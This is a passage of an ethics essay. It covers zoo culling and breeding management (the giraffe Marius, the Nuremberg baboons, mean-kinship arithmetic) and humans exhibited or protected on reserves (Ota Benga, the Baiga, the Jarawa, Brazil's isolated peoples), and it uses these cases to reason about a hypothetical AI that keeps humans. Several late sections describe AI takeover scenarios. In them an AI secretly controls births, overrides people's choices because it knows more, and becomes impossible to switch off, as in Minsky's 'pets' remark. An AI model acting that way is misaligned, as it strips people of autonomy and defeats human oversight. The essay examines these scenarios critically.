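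Copenhagen Zoo belongs to the European Association of Zoos and Aquaria (EAZA), whose members breed many species jointly. In a statement quoted in MPR News' *Copenhagen Zoo euthanizes giraffe despite online protest* (2014), the zoo explained that Marius's genes were "well represented in the breeding programme" and that its herd had no place for him. The European giraffe programme had agreed to his death. *Saving Species, One Individual at a Time* quotes the zoo's scientific director, Bengt Holst, as saying that Marius was one of just over a hundred reticulated giraffes in 35 European zoos and came from a line that had bred very well.

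A zoo herd normally has one adult bull and several females. Joerg Jebram, who coordinated the giraffe programme, says in the Washington Examiner's *Questions and answers about giraffe breeding* that a young bull must leave at 18 to 24 months, before he and the adult bull fight. Young bulls usually go to all-male groups, but none had a suitable place for Marius. Jebram also worried that a zoo outside the programme might sell Marius or his offspring to a circus or a private collector. That worry explains why Copenhagen refused the private buyer, but it is a weaker reason for refusing a well-run wildlife park, unless the programme preferred to keep the park's space for a giraffe with rarer genes.

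Copenhagen Zoo could have used contraception to prevent Marius's birth. Holst said that contraceptives harm giraffes' internal organs and that raising young is an important part of their natural behaviour, so the zoo preferred to let its giraffes breed and kill some of the offspring. Jebram added that contraception had until recently required sedation, and a sedated giraffe can break its neck when it falls. But by 2014 vets could inject females from a distance. American zoos rely much more on contraception. Science News' *Why was Marius, the euthanized giraffe, ever born?* reports that zoos have used it in more than 600 species, and that a centre at Saint Louis Zoo tracks its safety and considers it safe in many zoos, despite some side effects.

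Marius was unusual mainly for the publicity. Holst said in the BBC's *How many healthy animals do zoos put down?* that Copenhagen Zoo killed perhaps 20 to 30 healthy animals a year. EAZA's director put the European total at 3,000 to 5,000, including tadpoles, of which fewer than a few hundred were large animals. Records are patchy. Jebram believed that European zoos had killed two other young male giraffes since 2012, while the BBC counted five giraffes since October 2012, all in Denmark. Zoos in Edinburgh, London, Rotterdam and Zurich killed eleven Arabian oryx between 2000 and 2009, although captive breeding had saved that species from extinction.

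### How a programme chooses

Each programme has a coordinator, who uses its studbook of births, parentage and deaths to recommend which animals should breed, with whom, and which should move to another zoo. The main tool is mean kinship, an animal's average relatedness to the whole living population, itself included. Animals with lower mean kinship get higher priority for breeding. Ballou and Lacy proposed the method in 1994. According to *16 Years of breed management brings substantial improvement in population genetics*, the method did better than both random mating and only avoiding inbred pairs, and experiments with fruit flies led to the same conclusion.

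Suppose that a group of zoos has room for nine giraffes. Bull A and cow B have four calves, bull C and cow D have one, and the four parents are unrelated. If one draws a gene copy twice from the same animal, the two draws give the same copy half the time, so an animal's kinship with itself is 1/2. Kinship is 1/4 between parent and calf or between full siblings, and 0 between unrelated animals. For H, a young bull who is one of A and B's calves, the kinships add up to:

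1/2 (himself) + 2 × 1/4 (parents) + 3 × 1/4 (siblings) + 3 × 0 (the other family) = 1.75

Dividing by nine gives a mean kinship of 0.194.

| Giraffes | Sum of kinships | Mean kinship |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, parents of four | 1.50 each | 0.167 |
| Their four calves, including H | 1.75 each | 0.194 |
| C and D, parents of one | 0.75 each | 0.083 |
| Their calf | 1.00 | 0.111 |

The average for all nine is 0.154, so the herd has lost 15.4 per cent of its founders' variation. If H died and C and D had a second calf in his place, the average would fall to 0.142. The coordinator therefore has a reason to give H's place to another calf. His three siblings have the same mean kinship, but only H must leave his father's herd, and he becomes surplus if no all-male group has room.

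Killing H would not be necessary for genetic reasons alone. Coordinators can omit non-breeding animals from the calculation, as Novak and colleagues did with sterilised Przewalski's stallions. Castrating H would lower the average to 0.148, the same as killing him without replacing him. But he would still need somewhere to live, so C and D's second calf would have to wait. Managers use mean kinship to identify the animals that should not breed, then decide whether to keep them.

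EAZA lets the zoo that holds an animal decide whether to cull it. Under EAZA's statement on culling (2023), no member has to kill healthy animals, but a member that refuses must take full responsibility if its decision damages the wider population.

### The Nuremberg baboons

Nuremberg Zoo in Germany had fewer alternatives than Copenhagen. By 2025 it had 43 Guinea baboons in an enclosure meant for 25 adults and their young, and the crowded animals were injuring each other in fights. On 29 July it killed twelve of them, three males and nine females.

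Nuremberg Zoo's *Baboon Population Management* describes the zoo's earlier efforts. The zoo had tried contraception, but treated females became permanently infertile, and it gave up the method in 2018. Since 2011 it had placed only 16 baboons, in two zoos. Offers came from four countries, but one zoo was unsuitable and the others did not supply enough information about their enclosures. The director of a Welsh sanctuary called the zoo's questions insulting.

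Staff and outside scientists chose the baboons by age, sex, fitness and whether a female was pregnant or nursing. The zoo shot them in transport crates, because drugs would have made the meat unsafe for its lions and tigers. Two baboons died under the anaesthetic vets used to check for pregnancy. The zoo says the remaining group became calmer.

German law forbids killing a vertebrate without "reasonable cause", and in 2010 prosecutors took four Magdeburg zookeepers to court for killing three tiger cubs. Nuremberg's zoo and the city authorities believed that overcrowding was a reasonable cause. Euronews (2025) reported that animal rights groups filed a criminal complaint and blamed the Nuremberg zoo's breeding management. The group Pro Wildlife called the killing there avoidable.

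By July 2025 the zoo may have been unable to avoid killing the twelve baboons, unless it accepted a home it knew little about. But it had known about the problem since at least 2011 and still let the baboons breed. The zoo replies that they need to mate and raise young, and that a species declining in the wild needs a reserve population. EAZA zoos hold only 278 Guinea baboons. However, nobody plans to return any to the wild, so the breeding that led to the twelve deaths may never help the wild population.

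### Ageing zoo populations

Zoos that avoid such killings by preventing births can end up with ageing populations. Meireles, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues (2026), in *Aging populations threaten conservation goals of zoos*, studied 774 mammal populations in Europe and North America from 1970 to 2023. As care improved, animals lived longer and took up space needed for young ones. By 2023 the share of old animals was rising in 40 per cent of the surviving North American populations and 63 per cent of the European ones. The share of females that were breeding was falling in 49 per cent of the North American populations and 68 per cent of the European ones. Most populations had fewer than 150 animals, so a disease or a few bad breeding years could wipe some of them out.

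Contraception also adds to the ageing by making animals live longer. A study of 117 species, described in the Max Planck Society's *Contraception and castration increase lifespan in mammals*, found that contraception and sterilisation lengthened life by about 10 per cent on average. This complicates the argument that a zoo should reject contraception for the animals' own good.

Meireles and colleagues recommend letting animals breed and killing some of the surplus, which they call controlled mortality. They argue that only some of the zoos keeping a species would need to do this, and that the total number of animals killed need not rise, since lions and tigers eat meat anyway. Marcus Clauss, who led the team, told the news agency dpa that culling would probably be unnecessary if he could "constantly build new enclosures" (The Sunday Guardian's *Targeted killings needed to limit ageing zoo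 populations, study warns*).

The evidence of ageing is good, but the case for killing depends on further judgements. The data did not include causes of death, genetics or how many animals each zoo could hold. All but one of the researchers work for zoos or are closely involved with them, and Copenhagen Zoo helped to fund the lead author. Their results also suggest that zoos could instead keep fewer common species and give the room to threatened ones, because breeding had declined in most of the populations that zoos call high priority. Meireles and colleagues reply that this would take too long and abandon species that may need help later. Spain has banned killing for population control, and Javier Almunia, who heads the Iberian zoo association, fears that such bans will leave zoos with too few young animals, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The ageing of animals jeopardises the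 conservation objectives of zoos*.

Defenders of killing also deny that a painless death harms an animal. Holst said that what matters is a good life, "whether this life is long or short". EAZA stated in 2015 that welfare science treats the lack of life as neutral. This is hard to reconcile with how much zoos spend on curing animals that they could kill painlessly. Giraffes can live more than twenty years in zoos, so Marius lost most of a life that was apparently going well.

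*The Ethics of Killing Surplus Zoo Animals* (2018) argues that zoos wrong animals by letting them breed freely and killing the unwanted offspring. The zoo might answer that Marius would never have lived if it had used contraception. As with the condors, that could excuse breeding him but not killing him two years later, when the zoo had several offers of a home for him.

### Regan's rights view and the managers' reply

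In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Tom Regan argued that normal mammals aged a year or more are "subjects-of-a-life", meaning that they have desires, memories and some sense of their own future, and that their lives can go well or badly for them. He thought they all have equal inherent value, however useful or rare they are, so nobody may harm one merely because others would benefit more. He counted even a painless death as a harm because it takes away any good in the animal's future. On his view, the last giraffe would have no stronger claim to life than one of many, so Marius's mean kinship would have no bearing on whether the zoo was justified in killing him.

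Zoo managers reply that someone has to control animal numbers when space is limited. In the volume edited by Rowan, Hutchins pointed out that elephants in fenced parks can turn woodland into grassland or near-desert, and then starve along with other species. He considered culling them regrettable but absolutely necessary where their numbers grew too large. Holst compared the giraffe programme to deer parks, where managers shoot some of the herd to keep the rest healthy.

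The reply is strong for elephants. Regan could say that shooting them is an injustice while starvation is a misfortune, but it would be hard to admire a manager who watched a herd starve on that principle. The reply is much weaker for Marius, because the zoo had created the surplus itself and no other giraffe would have starved if he had moved to Britain. Regan's view also does not help a zoo choose between contraception and killing, because it condemns the confinement that makes the choice necessary. The managers can fairly ask what would then happen to species that survive only in captivity, and Regan's followers have to accept that some might die out.

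### How zoo officials weigh the individual

*Individuals Matter* (Clay and Visseren-Hamakers, 2022) analysed interviews with 79 people in France, South Korea and the United States, including zoo directors, vets, scientists and campaigners. Zoo staff who defended captive breeding tended to describe an animal as part of a lineage or as an "ambassador" for its wild relatives. Éric Joly, who directed the zoological and botanical gardens of France's natural history museum, said one could conserve a species without worrying about welfare as long as the animals reproduced. He admitted he had never asked himself the question before. Kim Bo-suk, acting director of Seoul's zoo, said the animals were being sacrificed for conservation, so the zoo owed them the best possible welfare.

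All the zoo staff said that people in their countries would not accept killing healthy surplus animals. Many saw no conflict with animal welfare, however, because the animal would not suffer. "Nobody suffers, except by dying", said Dylan Duby, a vet at the Ménagerie in Paris, who still found such killing hard to accept. Michel Saint Jalme, the Ménagerie's director, had once been willing to sacrifice one animal to produce three others, but had come to think more about individuals. Roland Simon, who runs another French zoo, defended culling his dholes (Asian wild dogs) because he was convinced they would attack each other if he stopped them breeding.

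Clay and Visseren-Hamakers conclude that people who justify these practices fail to see animals as valuable in themselves, although zoos increasingly treat animals as individuals in daily care. That seems too harsh on Duby and Saint Jalme, whose unease would make little sense if they valued only the species. The researchers also found interviewees through one another's recommendations and included no zoos in Denmark or Germany, so the study cannot show how common each attitude is.

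EAZA's 2015 statement, revised after Marius's death, allows conservation goals to "take precedence over the right to life of specific individual animals". This grants animals the right to life that Regan claimed for them, but lets a zoo association decide when to override it.

### Births and deaths on a human reserve

The same arithmetic would apply to a keeper that maintained a fixed number of humans. If nobody enters or leaves, births must equal deaths, so there could be no births if nobody ever died. On a reserve of 10,000 people who all live to 80, there can be 125 births a year. If the keeper's medicine lets everyone live to 1,000, there can be only ten, and the number of children under 18 falls from 2,250 to 180.

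The keeper might not have to force anyone at first. In many countries women already have fewer than two children on average, so it might need to encourage births. But the number of children people want is unlikely to keep the population at a fixed size forever, and the keeper would then have to prevent births, compel them or kill people. A population that grows by 1 per cent a year doubles in about 70 years, so a larger reserve would only delay the problem, as Nuremberg Zoo says of a larger baboon enclosure.

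Almost everyone would condemn killing people to make room, whether or not they accept Regan's view of giraffes. Controlling births is less terrible but still a serious interference, because having children is central to many people's life plans. Under China's one-child policy, officials enforced birth limits with fines and sometimes forced abortions and sterilisations. An AI could be gentler, for instance by adding a harmless contraceptive to the water, but people who did not know about it could not object.

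On a small reserve, the keeper might also want to choose who has children. A calculation like the coordinator's would rank a woman with three sisters below an only child, however much she wanted a family. Unlike giraffes, people could propose a fairer method, such as a lottery or an equal allowance for everyone. They could also challenge the limit on their number. Clauss would not need to kill surplus animals if he could keep building enclosures. A very powerful AI probably could keep building, so it would owe people a reason for setting a limit.

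## People put on display or kept apart for their protection

Humans have also been exhibited, or have lived inside boundaries that outsiders drew to protect them. Unlike Happy and Marius, some of these people, or others close to them, have explained what they thought was wrong with it.

### Ota Benga in the Monkey House

In September 1906 the Bronx Zoo exhibited a young man called Ota Benga. He was a Mbuti, from one of the Central African forest peoples whom Europeans called pygmies. Samuel Verner, an American explorer and former missionary, had brought him and several other Congolese men to the United States for the St Louis World's Fair of 1904. *Understanding Our History* (2020), by the Wildlife Conservation Society, which runs the zoo, gives two accounts of how he came to be there. One passage says that Verner brought him by force, and another that he "reportedly decided to stay" with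 Verner when the others went home. Much of the evidence about what Benga wanted comes from Verner, who stood to gain from exhibiting him.

When Verner had to travel south in 1906, he left Benga first at the American Museum of Natural History and then at the zoo. The zoo's director, William Hornaday, put Benga in the Monkey House, in what The Hill describes as an iron cage. Benga shared it with an orangutan for part of the time. Hornaday called this an ethnological exhibit and said the zoo was taking excellent care of Benga.

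Black ministers in New York protested within days. Their spokesman, the Reverend James Gordon, who ran an orphanage in Brooklyn, told reporters that Black people were "worthy of being considered human beings, with souls", and had suffered enough without the zoo exhibiting one of them with apes. As a Christian, he also objected that the zoo was using Benga to advertise Darwin's theory of evolution. The zoo then let Benga out of the cage to walk about the grounds, where crowds followed and jeered at him. Few of his own words survive, but his actions showed fairly clearly that he resented his treatment. He shot arrows at visitors who annoyed him and threatened keepers with a knife, and Hornaday complained to Verner that he had become unmanageable.

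On 28 September Gordon took Benga to the orphanage. From 1910 Benga lived in Lynchburg, Virginia, where he worked in a tobacco factory. He hoped to go back to Africa but could not afford the passage, and the First World War then disrupted shipping. He killed himself in 1916.

The display would have been wrong even if Hornaday was right that Benga was well fed and comfortable, and the jeering crowds outside the cage are good evidence of why. Visitors came to look at Benga as a specimen, and by putting him among monkeys the zoo invited them to think he was barely human. Unlike the bear in the Moscow Circus, Benga could see that people were laughing at him. The display also insulted people who had never been near the zoo, which is why Gordon could complain on behalf of Black Americans in general. Even if Benga had agreed to it, his agreement would have meant little, because he depended on Verner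 and was thousands of miles from home. He remained dependent after his release, spending nearly ten years in a country he had not chosen and could not leave.

In July 2020 Samper (2020), the society's chief executive, apologised for Benga's treatment. He also condemned the racist writings of two of the society's founders, Madison Grant and Henry Fairfield Osborn, who had promoted eugenics. It was the society's first formal apology, according to The New York Times. The Inquirer's *Zoo officials apologize for display of African man in 1906* reports that the society had begun examining its history for its 125th anniversary, and that the protests after the police killing of George Floyd also prompted the apology. Samper called the episode "unconscionable racial intolerance", which is true but covers only part of what Gordon said. A keeper that exhibited humans of every race on equal terms would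 not be racist, but Gordon could still object that it was treating human beings as animals.

### Parks with people in them

Benga's case was unusual mainly for the setting. *Idealizing Inhabited Wilderness* (Rashkow, 2014) cites an estimate that exhibitors showed some 35,000 people to European and American audiences between 1800 and 1950. Some exhibitors claimed to be recording peoples who would soon be gone. J. S. Tyler, who exhibited a group of southern African "Bushmen" in London in the 1840s, said their extermination was inevitable and that museums in London and Paris already held stuffed skins.

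Others hoped to keep such peoples alive in parks. The American painter George Catlin travelled up the Missouri River in 1832 and afterwards called for "a nation's Park, containing man and beast", where visitors could watch Native Americans in traditional dress hunting buffalo. Rashkow considers this the first appeal for a national park. Africa's first national park was founded in the Belgian Congo in 1925. Carl Akeley, the taxidermist behind it, hoped it would save the local pygmies as well as the gorillas. His wife, Mary Jobe Akeley, wanted scientists to study the pygmies without instilling in them "a desire for white men's goods and chattels".

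None of these plans gave the inhabitants a secure place, because the keeper could change its mind. In Tanganyika, now Tanzania, British officials at first let Maasai herders stay in the Serengeti park because they thought the Maasai lived in harmony with nature, but tried to make them conform when they did not fit that picture. After the Belgian Congo became independent, its new government began to force people out of its national parks. Rashkow quotes a Twa, a member of another of the peoples called pygmies, who said of the result, "We are heading toward extinction."

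In 1937 Robert Marshall, chief forester of the US Office of Indian Affairs, persuaded the government to declare sixteen areas on Native American reservations, 4.8 million acres in all, either "roadless" or "wild". He argued that Native American cultures had developed in wilderness and would survive best there. He had not asked the tribes, but they lost little by his plan because, unlike the pygmies of the Belgian park, they could veto it. Many opposed the designation because they wanted no more federal interference. The government had dropped the category by 1961.

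### Elwin's plan for the Baiga

The best-known argument about such a park took place in India. The Baiga of central India traditionally practised *bewar*, a form of shifting cultivation in which they cleared and burned a patch of forest, farmed it for a few years and moved on. British officials disliked the practice, and in 1890 they set up a reserve called the Baiga Chak. According to Vikalp Sangam's *Sowing the seeds of Swaraj*, the officials banned bewar everywhere outside it. Baiga who wanted to keep farming this way were therefore confined to the reserve.

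Verrier Elwin, an English anthropologist who had first come to India as a missionary, lived for years in villages in the region. In *The Baiga* (1939) he proposed "a sort of National Park" for the Baiga and thousands of their Gond neighbours. He later explained the proposal in *Beating a dead horse* (1960). A Tribes Commissioner would govern a wild and remote area, but tribal councils and village headmen would regain much of their old authority. The inhabitants would be free to hunt and fish. Outsiders would need a licence to settle, and missionaries would not be allowed to break up tribal life. Any help would be welcome as long as it left tribal culture and freedom intact.

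Elwin's reasons were mostly practical. Moneylenders, landlords, merchants and corrupt officials were taking what little the tribes had, and the British government did almost nothing about it. There were almost no roads or hospitals, and officials prevented Elwin from opening schools. He thought the tribes needed protection until somebody could help them competently. He later denied having wanted to preserve Baiga culture, saying that the Baiga "had very little culture" and that the urgent problem was keeping them alive. This defence is odd because he had also made the safety of tribal culture a condition of any help.

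The sociologist G. S. Ghurye called Elwin an isolationist and a "no-changer". Ghurye regarded India's tribes as "backward Hindus" who belonged in the national mainstream. He said Elwin's park would have no schools and would admit only agreeable outsiders, and that its people would stay in happy innocence until civilisation was fit to teach them. Elwin replied that Ghurye had distorted his views. By Elwin's own account, the plan allowed for schools that would teach through crafts, but only "if education was introduced", so Ghurye's complaint had some basis.

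Other critics said that Elwin wanted to keep the tribes as museum specimens for anthropologists. After Elwin became the government's adviser on tribes in north-east India, the socialist politician Ram Manohar Lohia accused him of treating them "as domestic cattle". The charge has lasted, and *Revisiting the Life and Works of Verrier Elwin in Northeast India* (Zehol and Marak, 2025) includes a section headed "Tribes in a Zoo?"

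Comparing Elwin's park to a zoo is unfair to his motives. The park had no visitors to entertain, and he wanted its inhabitants to live as freely as possible, whereas Catlin wanted a spectacle and Akeley a field laboratory. But Elwin proposed that a commissioner whom the Baiga had not chosen should decide who could enter and which changes were good for them. Ghurye's alternative was no better in this respect, since he wanted to bring the tribes into Hindu society whether or not they wished to join.

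Elwin had begun to change his position by the second edition of his pamphlet *The Aboriginals*, in 1944. He now thought that about twenty million tribal people needed the same things as other Indian villagers: freedom, medicine, education and better farming. He wanted only the five million in the remotest hills to be left alone, and only until the government had the money and trained staff to help them properly. He called this "a desperate measure". After India's independence in 1947, he decided that isolation no longer made sense, because the new government was willing to spend money on the tribes. By 1960 he wanted roads into their territory and regretted the phrase "National Park". He endorsed Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru's five principles, which included respecting tribal rights to land, training local people as administrators and imposing nothing on anyone.

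The last principle is hard to reconcile with Elwin's remark in the same essay that modern life would reach the tribes "whether we like it or not, whether they like it or not". He had listened to the tribes and changed his mind about what was good for them, but he had not concluded that they should decide. Campaigners for the Baiga still use the slogan "Bewar Swaraj", meaning self-rule for shifting cultivation, which comes from a passage where Elwin quoted a Baiga man called Ketu.

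Part of the district where Elwin wanted his park is now Kanha, a national park and tiger reserve. In *Unfavoured Species*, Niyogi (2023) describes visiting a grove there that is sacred to the Baiga and finding that the people who used to worship in it had gone.

### The Jarawa and the road

The Jarawa are a people of about 400 who live in the forests of the Andaman Islands, in the Bay of Bengal. Under a 1956 regulation, the Indian government made their territory a reserve and barred most outsiders. For decades the Jarawa also guarded it with bows and arrows. In 1996 a young Jarawa man named Enmai broke his leg and spent several months in a hospital in Port Blair, the islands' capital. After he returned to the forest, groups of Jarawa began to visit settlements. According to the magazine Himal, the Jarawa themselves chose to put down their weapons in 1998.

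By then the Andaman Trunk Road ran through the reserve. The government had built it in the 1970s and 1980s to connect settlements in the north with Port Blair, and 49 kilometres of it cross Jarawa land. *Jarawa as Spectacle 2.0* (Dwivedi, 2026) describes what followed. The Supreme Court ordered this stretch closed in 2002, but the islands' administration kept it open. Settlers made the serious argument that they needed it for supplies and medical care, but tour operators also used it to sell trips to see the Jarawa, which campaigners called "human safaris". Tourists threw biscuits from their cars. In 2012 a leaked video showed Jarawa women, partly undressed, dancing for food at the demand of outsiders.

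In July 2012 the Supreme Court banned tourism in the reserve and a five-kilometre zone around it, and in January 2013 it barred tourists from the road. Traffic into the reserve fell by about two-thirds, according to Scoop's *Indian Supreme Court ‘reverses order’ to ban ‘human safaris’* (2013), but the court reportedly lifted the order after about six weeks. The administration later opened a ferry route for tourists, and said in 2017 that they could still take the road. Vehicles now travel in convoys. The Hindu's *Expensive transport project in Andamans threatens Jarawas, fragile forests* describes a bus announcement that prohibited taking photographs, giving food and stopping. Within minutes the convoy had spread over several kilometres. Counterview (2026) reported that the convoys were still running in March 2026 and called the arrangement a "fragile theatre" of enforcement.

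Dwivedi argues that the safari has partly moved online. People post videos of Jarawa by the roadside, sometimes earning money from advertisements, and viewers can now stare at the Jarawa without leaving home. Others use messaging groups to learn where to look.

The law gives the Jarawa a large territory, and official policy since 2004 has promised them "maximum autonomy and minimum interference". Unlike Benga, they are not caged and can walk back into the forest. They nevertheless became exhibits inside a reserve the government had created to protect them. They chose to open its boundary, probably because they wanted some of what lay outside, but they could not then keep out people who came to stare, because those people had a road and a police escort and the state would not stop them.

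Nearly all the public argument about the Jarawa has come from judges, officials, settlers and campaigners rather than the Jarawa themselves. Survival International, a London-based campaign group, says in *'Human safaris' to the Jarawa* that it supports neither isolating nor integrating them, because they are the best judges of any change to their lives. A statement in the Taipei Times (2013) likewise called for the Jarawa to control how much contact they have and of what kind. If they did, some might want more contact than the campaigners expect, for example to get medical care like the hospital treatment that Enmai, a young Jarawa man, received for his broken leg.

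### Brazil's no-contact policy

For much of the twentieth century the Brazilian government sent expeditions to make contact with isolated peoples in the Amazon. Many of those peoples then died of diseases to which they had no immunity, such as measles and flu. Since 1987 the rule has been to protect isolated peoples from a distance (Rossini, 2026, *Por que o Brasil não faz contato com povos indígenas isolados?*). Officials of FUNAI, the indigenous affairs agency, look for signs of a group, map its territory, restrict access and watch for intruders, but do not approach. Brazil now has 115 records of isolated peoples (Oliveira, 2026, *Brasil tem 115 registros de povos indígenas isolados*). The government has confirmed 29 and is studying the other 86.

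In June 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in the journal *Science* that this policy was a mistake. They believed that isolated groups could not last, because the groups are small and inbred, an epidemic could destroy them, and miners, loggers and hunters keep invading their land. They concluded that governments should begin contact deliberately, since it will come sooner or later. A team of doctors and interpreters would bring food and stay for more than a year, which they thought could reduce deaths to nearly zero.

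They also denied that isolation was a free choice, and wrote that these peoples were "unlikely" to stay isolated if they knew that contact would not lead to massacre and enslavement. Kim Hill had some evidence for this from nearly thirty years of work with recently contacted groups. According to Arizona State University's *Controlled contact key to protecting isolated tribes*, people in these groups often said that they had hidden because they were afraid of being killed or enslaved, and that after a peaceful contact they valued the medicine and the company.

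Indigenous groups responded angrily to the proposal for controlled contact. Ten indigenous organisations from Brazil, Paraguay and Peru called it "both dangerous and illegal" in Survival International's *Open letter to U.S. anthropologists Kim Hill and Robert S. Walker*. One of them represents the Aché of Paraguay, whose contact with outsiders Walker and Hill had cited as a success. A group of Peruvian indigenous federations, quoted in Forest Peoples Programme's *Controlled contact or leave them alone?*, found it "arrogant and irresponsible" for outsiders to think they should have the final say on how indigenous people live. Olímpio Guajajara, of Brazil's Guajajara people, feared another genocide and said of the plan, "We will not allow this to happen", in Survival International's *A Dangerous Controversy*.

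The journalist David Hill (2015), in *Scientists Must Let World’s Most Isolated Tribes Make Own Decisions*, examined the evidence for safe contact. Three peoples in Peru had suffered terribly in recent decades:

| People | Share who died after contact |
|---|---|
| Matsigenka-Nanti, since the 1970s | 30–50% |
| Nahua (also called Yora), 1980s | Almost 50% |
| Chitonahua, since the 1990s | About 25% |

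Walker and Kim Hill had cited the contact with the Yora as peaceful. A better medical team would surely save many lives, but it would have to work for a year or more in places where the state can do very little. David Hill notes that the government expected to need at least three years to build a toilet near one of Peru's largest gas projects.

He also questioned whether contact was inevitable. Missionaries, loggers or energy companies played a part in four of the last five cases in Peru in which an apparently new group came into lasting contact. The fifth may have begun by accident. Governments can refuse to license gas drilling on a people's land more easily than they can stop drug traffickers from crossing it. Conrad Feather (2015) added in *Isolated tribes* that Peru had opened about a third of the Yora's own protected area to gas extraction. Walker and Kim Hill blamed Peru's policy of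 leaving people alone, but Peru had never really followed that policy.

FUNAI's experts knew the results of the older policy from experience. Eighteen of them wrote in an open letter, reported by Jo Griffin of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that "there is never absolute control in contact situations". They pointed out that several isolated populations in the Amazon had grown under the new policy. But others have done badly. Survival International believed that one, the Kawahiva, had halved over thirty years to fewer than three dozen people.

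The critics of Walker and Kim Hill have the better argument, although Survival International goes too far in calling contact "always fatal". Many contacted peoples survive, and some of their members wrote to oppose Walker and Hill. An isolated group can still choose contact later, but it cannot undo a measles outbreak. Loftin defended captive breeding because it keeps future options open, and the same reasoning supports leaving isolated groups alone unless a group is about to die out and nobody can remove the cause.

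The two sides also disagree less about emergencies than their language suggests. Feather wanted medical teams ready to act if an isolated people made contact. David Hill wrote that nobody should refuse contact to people who clearly want it or keep them in a "human zoo". They mainly disagree about who should initiate contact.

In November 2026 some isolated Awá-Guajá walked out of the forest in the state of Maranhão and accepted food from villagers who were Guajajara, Olímpio's people, according to The Brazilian Report's *Isolated Awá leave the forest, testing Brazil's no-contact policy* (2026). It is unclear whether the Awá wanted company or had little choice. ABC News' *Rare encounter with isolated Indigenous people in Brazil raises concerns over safety* (2026) reports growing threats to their forest. In February 2025 an isolated man visited a settlement in the state of Amazonas and went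 back to the forest the next day, according to Scoop's *Brazil*. Treating either visit as permission for outsiders to follow the visitors home would be a mistake.

Within days of the Awá leaving the forest, photographs of them had spread around the world and made them a spectacle. Ortiz (2026), in *Resistência Awá-Guajá e a face oculta do indigenismo tutelar contemporâneo*, complained that the encounter was feeding curiosity about their supposed peculiarities when it should have prompted discussion of the conditions they need to keep living as they do.

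### Who may open and close the boundary

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. Article 3 gives indigenous peoples a right to self-determination, by which they "freely determine their political status and freely pursue their economic, social and cultural development". Article 8 prohibits forced assimilation, and Article 10 prohibits removing them from their lands by force. The Declaration is not a treaty, so it does not bind states by itself, and Article 46 rules out using it to break up a country. Self-determination here usually means control over land and local affairs rather than independence.

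On this view, Elwin and Ghurye were arguing about the wrong question. A letter in The New York Review of Books in 2012 called isolation and integration "false options", because a people might want either, or some of each, and might change its mind. A protective boundary respects a people's autonomy if they want it and can enforce or reopen it themselves, but not if someone else put it there for their good and will decide when to remove it.

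The Sentinelese, who live on another of the Andaman Islands, have a boundary of the first kind. They attack people who land, and in 2018 they killed John Allen Chau, an American missionary. India largely leaves them alone. Some isolated groups in Peru block paths with crossed spears or fire warning arrows. The Baiga Chak was a boundary of the second kind, because the Baiga did not choose it and could not farm in their own way outside it.

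The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *For the first time, the I/A Court H.R. rules on the scope* (2025) describes a ruling close to this view. The case concerned the Tagaeri and Taromenane, isolated peoples of the Ecuadorian Amazon. In 1999 Ecuador created a zone for them where oil and timber extraction was banned, but it did not fix the zone's boundaries until 2007 and did not keep intruders out. The court held that respect for a people's choice to remain isolated must guide everything the state does about them. It approved of the zone but wanted a way to enlarge it, because these peoples move around and cross its boundaries. According to Mongabay (2025), the court also held that leaving a people uncontacted "doesn't mean abandoning this population to its fate".

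The test is hard to apply because nobody can ask an isolated people what they want without making the contact they may be trying to avoid. Officials have to infer it from spears, arrows and flight. Their relatives can help. In May 2025 representatives of twelve recently contacted communities met in Peru, and reddmonitor published their declaration in *Recently contacted Indigenous communities in Peru call for a halt*. It said their isolated relatives' choice to avoid contact "is a human right, not a 'conservation management strategy'". The representatives were as critical of conservation groups as of loggers, because protected areas had shut them out of forests they depended on. "We are not zoo exhibits," they added. Some of them were Chitonahua, who had good reason to know the harm contact can do. The representatives have a much better claim to speak for isolated people than the Cheyenne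 Mountain Zoo had to speak for its elephants, although even relatives may disagree with one another or guess wrong.

If people hide only because they expect outsiders to kill them, as Kim Hill's informants said, their choice to stay isolated is not entirely free. They may also have adapted their desires to their conditions, as Gruen warns that captives do. That is a reason to remove the loggers and gunmen so that the people can choose again, but it doesn't give outsiders the right to choose for them.

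Self-determination is also a right of peoples, and a people can mistreat or overrule its members. A sick woman might want a doctor when her elders want nobody to come. The Ecuadorian case included two sisters, aged about six and two, whom attackers had taken from the forest in 2013. The state initially left the girls with the attackers, let them be separated, and ignored their opinions when deciding their future. They could hardly go home, and no collective right could settle what should happen to them. A boundary that respects autonomy must therefore let individuals leave, and they need people outside who will help them without using them as a pretext for removing everyone else.

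An AI that kept humans would have less excuse than the Brazilian government for guessing what people wanted, because it could ask them without infecting them with diseases such as measles. It might, however, be tempted by Walker and Kim Hill's argument that people would choose differently if they had full information. An AI that knew more than any human could say this about every human choice, and it would often be right about the facts. The Peruvian federations replied that the decision belonged to the people who would have to live with it. That reply would still hold, because the federations never claimed to know more than the anthropologists.

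Enforcement would be a greater problem. Some writers propose to reserve the Earth for humans, and the people living there would want to be able to keep machines out. The Sentinelese can keep outsiders away with bows because India chooses not to send soldiers. The Jarawa gave up their bows and have depended on courts and officials ever since. Outsiders also helped in most of the cases that ended well. Gordon could appeal to New York's newspapers, and the Tagaeri and Taromenane had lawyers and an international court. People kept by an AI would have no such allies unless some other power, human or machine, was willing and able to oppose their keeper.

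## The AI zookeeper: humans kept for the keeper's own purposes

In 1970 Marvin Minsky told a journalist that computers might one day take control and that people might never get it back. "We would survive at their sufferance," he said. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The quotation appears in *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a Life magazine article about a robot that could find a wooden block and push it off a platform. Minsky also predicted a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years, though he later said that Darrach had misquoted him.

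*This week in The History of AI at AIWS.net* calls the remark about pets a warning, and the rest of the conversation supports this. Minsky thought that governments might let computers run their economies and defences, and would then find that switching them off was like cutting off a country's food supply. Without being hostile, one of those computers might come to rate its own efficiency above its duties to people. It would have no particular reason to want humans around, so they would be lucky if it kept them. Minsky did not say what it would keep them for. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has since used the comparison with pets to argue about freedom, but a keeper's motives also affect how many people it keeps and how they live.

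### Tegmark's zookeeper

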